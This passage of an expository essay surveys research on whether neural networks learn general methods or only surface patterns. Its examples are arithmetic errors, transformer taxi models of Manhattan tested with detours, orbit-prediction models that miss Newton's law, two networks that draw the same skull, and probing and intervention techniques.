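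The prompt asked for just the answer, and most people would fail a 20-digit sum under that restriction, although the comparison is less apt for systems that can work through a problem privately before replying. But people can do the sum on paper because they know a method that works for any length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that a language model may be able to follow such a method without using it by default. When one of Google's Gemini Pro models was just asked to add two numbers, its errors followed no regular pattern as the numbers got longer. When the researchers made it split the numbers into digits and write out every step, its accuracy fell along a smooth curve. They suspect that the model normally switches between methods depending on length.

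Later studies have found both partial rules and shared structure. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the bag-of-heuristics explanation to comparisons of measurements, while *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes an internal frame for numbers that a model uses across operations.

### Detours in Manhattan

A city's streets don't follow a short rule, as addition does, but anyone with a map of them can find a route between any two places. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network would learn such a map from directions alone. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north, north-west and east. The models never saw the real map, which has 4,580 intersections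 and 9,846 streets connecting them.

One model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes produced valid routes for 99 per cent of new pairs of places, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A second model, trained on 91 million random walks that wander on their way to the destination, also produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time.

Valid turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces tall, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, though it contains no information about the board.

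They therefore introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 |
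| 50% | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 |

The most striking result is in the second row, where each move had a 1 per cent chance of a detour. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 moves, so about a third of such routes would include at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Nearly a third of the first model's routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

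A detour tests this model as a kerb tests a glass tyre. The model doesn't need a map to follow an undisturbed shortest route, because it can continue as similar routes in its training data did. The kerb and the detour both create a situation that the original handles because of its underlying principle, and the copy fails at once. Vafa and colleagues had to understand what a map is useful for before they could devise this test.

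The model trained on random walks performed much better, but Vafa and colleagues doubted that it had a proper map either. It should have allowed the same ways of continuing whenever two routes led to the same corner and had the same destination, but it scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this test. When they drew the map implied by its directions, streets ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct directions with the same number of random mistakes added gave a much more sensible map.

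The same paper also tested language models on seating puzzles about three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often accepted different further clues after each. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest. The lessons about testing from the small, specialised taxi models have dated less.

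### The map inside one of the taxi models

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same kind of models. They found a map in the one trained on random walks. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, for 99.6 per cent of intersections. Given an intersection and a turn, they could also read out the correct next intersection 89 per cent of the time. The model also had a sort of compass, a pattern of activity that represents the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

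The model gets lost because of how it stores the map. Each intersection has its own pattern of activity across 1,600 units, but most of the variation between the patterns fits into only 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. The right pattern is normally by far the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has made 60 or more moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which hardly ever occurs in the training data. Another intersection's pattern can then take over, and the model chooses a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location.

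Patterns tend to overlap for intersections that allow the same turns, so mixing up those intersections often does no harm. The model can also usually recover its position from the last few moves.

As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of ordinary test rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In their version of the hardest detour test, the share of successful rides rose from 63 to 72 per cent, though more than a quarter still failed.

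The models trained on shortest routes turned out differently. In the smaller of the two, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of the intersections, and the model completed none of the detour rides. It did have a working sense of direction, which, combined with a good memory for common routes, would probably be enough to navigate well as long as no roads were closed.

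The two kinds of model failed for different reasons. The 2024 conclusion still seems right for the models trained on shortest routes but now looks too harsh for the random-walk model. Much of the difference comes from the training data, because random walks show what happens after all sorts of turns, including pointless ones. The formula ax + by + c is a smaller example of the same problem, since it went wrong because both training examples added up to 5.

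The distinction matters to an engineer, who would work on position tracking in a model that has a good map but loses its place, and on the training data for the other model. Passengers might not care, since a taxi that loses its place doesn't get them home even if its map is good.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and could predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, proportional to

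m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Kepler's rule covers a planet going round a star. Newton's also covers falling apples and the paths of spacecraft.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on orbits learns the principles behind them or only their surface behaviour. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further, on a small number of correct values, to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used forces to predict orbits should have needed very few examples.

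The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used software that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions in five samples of solar systems. It produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three didn't include distance at all. When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found Newton's law every time, so the examples were good enough to recover it.

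They also ran a small test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's whole path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 moments, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor, although these models can surely recite Newton's law. This result, too, is weak evidence about current systems, because the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, which made the task harder, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

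*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the specialised model failed. The experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 slots and given every slot an arbitrary code. The network had to learn from scratch that slot 3,000 is next to slot 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate measure of distance, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

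Liu and colleagues fed the network the coordinates directly, on a simplified set of orbits, and added some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network now predicted well, but it still didn't find Newton's law and fitted ellipses instead. When it could use the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

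We can see why two positions make such a difference. Without any force, a planet would simply repeat its last step, so over a short time interval

next position ≈ current position + last step + acceleration × (time interval)².

The two positions directly give the current position and the last step, so anything that predicts the next position well must compute the acceleration, which in these simulations equals the force per unit of mass. The network did learn the force, but only after people who already knew Newton's law had removed the easier alternative.

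The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because 100 positions average out noise better than two. Kepler's rule is a real regularity, so it would be unfair to call an ellipse mere surface behaviour. But the rule fails when a second star passes by, while Newton's law still holds. Liu and colleagues expect a network that computes forces to do better in such unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this or check that the network uses the forces they could read out of it.

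### Two networks that draw the same skull

Detours and force tests work because they present the network with something new. That isn't possible with the networks Kumar and colleagues studied, which take the position of a single point in a picture and return its colour. Running such a network on every point draws the whole picture, which shows everything the network does.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking their favourites from random variations. After many generations, one line of images had become a skull, which nobody had set out to make. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to draw this skull, and the two pictures look identical.

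The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, the left and right halves of the picture appear as mirror images from the early layers on, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the last layer. Changing one parameter in the bred network can make the mouth taller or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it just smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to messy code that does the same job in several places in slightly different ways.

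This is the strongest support for premise 3, because two systems can agree on everything an observer could check and still work differently. It also limits what follows from that premise. If the role is to draw this skull, the two networks are functionally equivalent, and no further test of their output could give anyone a reason not to choose the trained one. The difference matters only to someone who wants to change the network, for example to draw a different face.

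Kumar and colleagues worry that large language models are built like the second network. Their direct evidence comes from three small pictures, and the people who bred those pictures may have preferred symmetry from the start. For language models, they rely mostly on odd failures. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it had no single way of counting. GPT-4 gets both right. In early 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence, and it could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

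Failures like these tend to disappear within a model generation or two. Kumar and colleagues accept this, but point out that a model might improve because it has found one general way of counting, or because it now has separate tricks for pencils and chickens. We can't distinguish between these explanations by asking the model more questions about chickens.

### What each kind of test can show

Of these tests, only trials in new conditions work without access to a system's insides. A failure shows where a model stops matching the system it imitates, but not why, and the two kinds of taxi model failed the same test for different reasons. A success is stronger evidence of a general method when the system could not have memorised the answers. Solving a few familiar-looking puzzles is weak evidence by this standard, but a network that reliably added pairs of 20-digit numbers would have to contain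 some general method, because there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs, far more than any network could store.

Researchers often inspect a network with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity to predict something of interest, such as the taxi's position. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can read out from information that the network uses to produce its output. In 2024, a probe found the right intersection in 91 per cent of examples from the model trained on shortest routes, even though that model could hardly handle a single detour. (Beckmann and colleagues got a much lower figure, partly because they counted how many intersections they could identify reliably instead of averaging over examples.) Probes also find only what someone thought to look for. An investigator who had never thought of angles might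 have taken a long time to understand the modular addition network.

Changing a network's internal signals tests whether it uses the information they carry. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections that were one move from the same destination but required different turns. When the taxi was at one intersection, they replaced the model's signal for that position with its signal for the other. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that was right for the other intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when given the signal for a random intersection. This is strong evidence that the model uses its map to choose turns. Randi and colleagues applied the same logic to worms by activating single neurons with light.

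An intervention can distinguish mechanisms that observation can't. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes pairs of internal representations that match in every observable way but respond differently when someone changes them, as the two skull networks do. But the researcher still has to guess what to change, and the change may push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

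In all the successful cases, researchers had something to compare the network with. The modular addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, and the mathematics is fully understood. The larger taxi models have 1.5 billion parameters, but researchers could compare them with the official map of Manhattan. Nobody has a complete and correct account of medicine or law, so researchers can look for particular facts and methods inside a language model that answers questions about these subjects, but they can't easily tell how much is missing.
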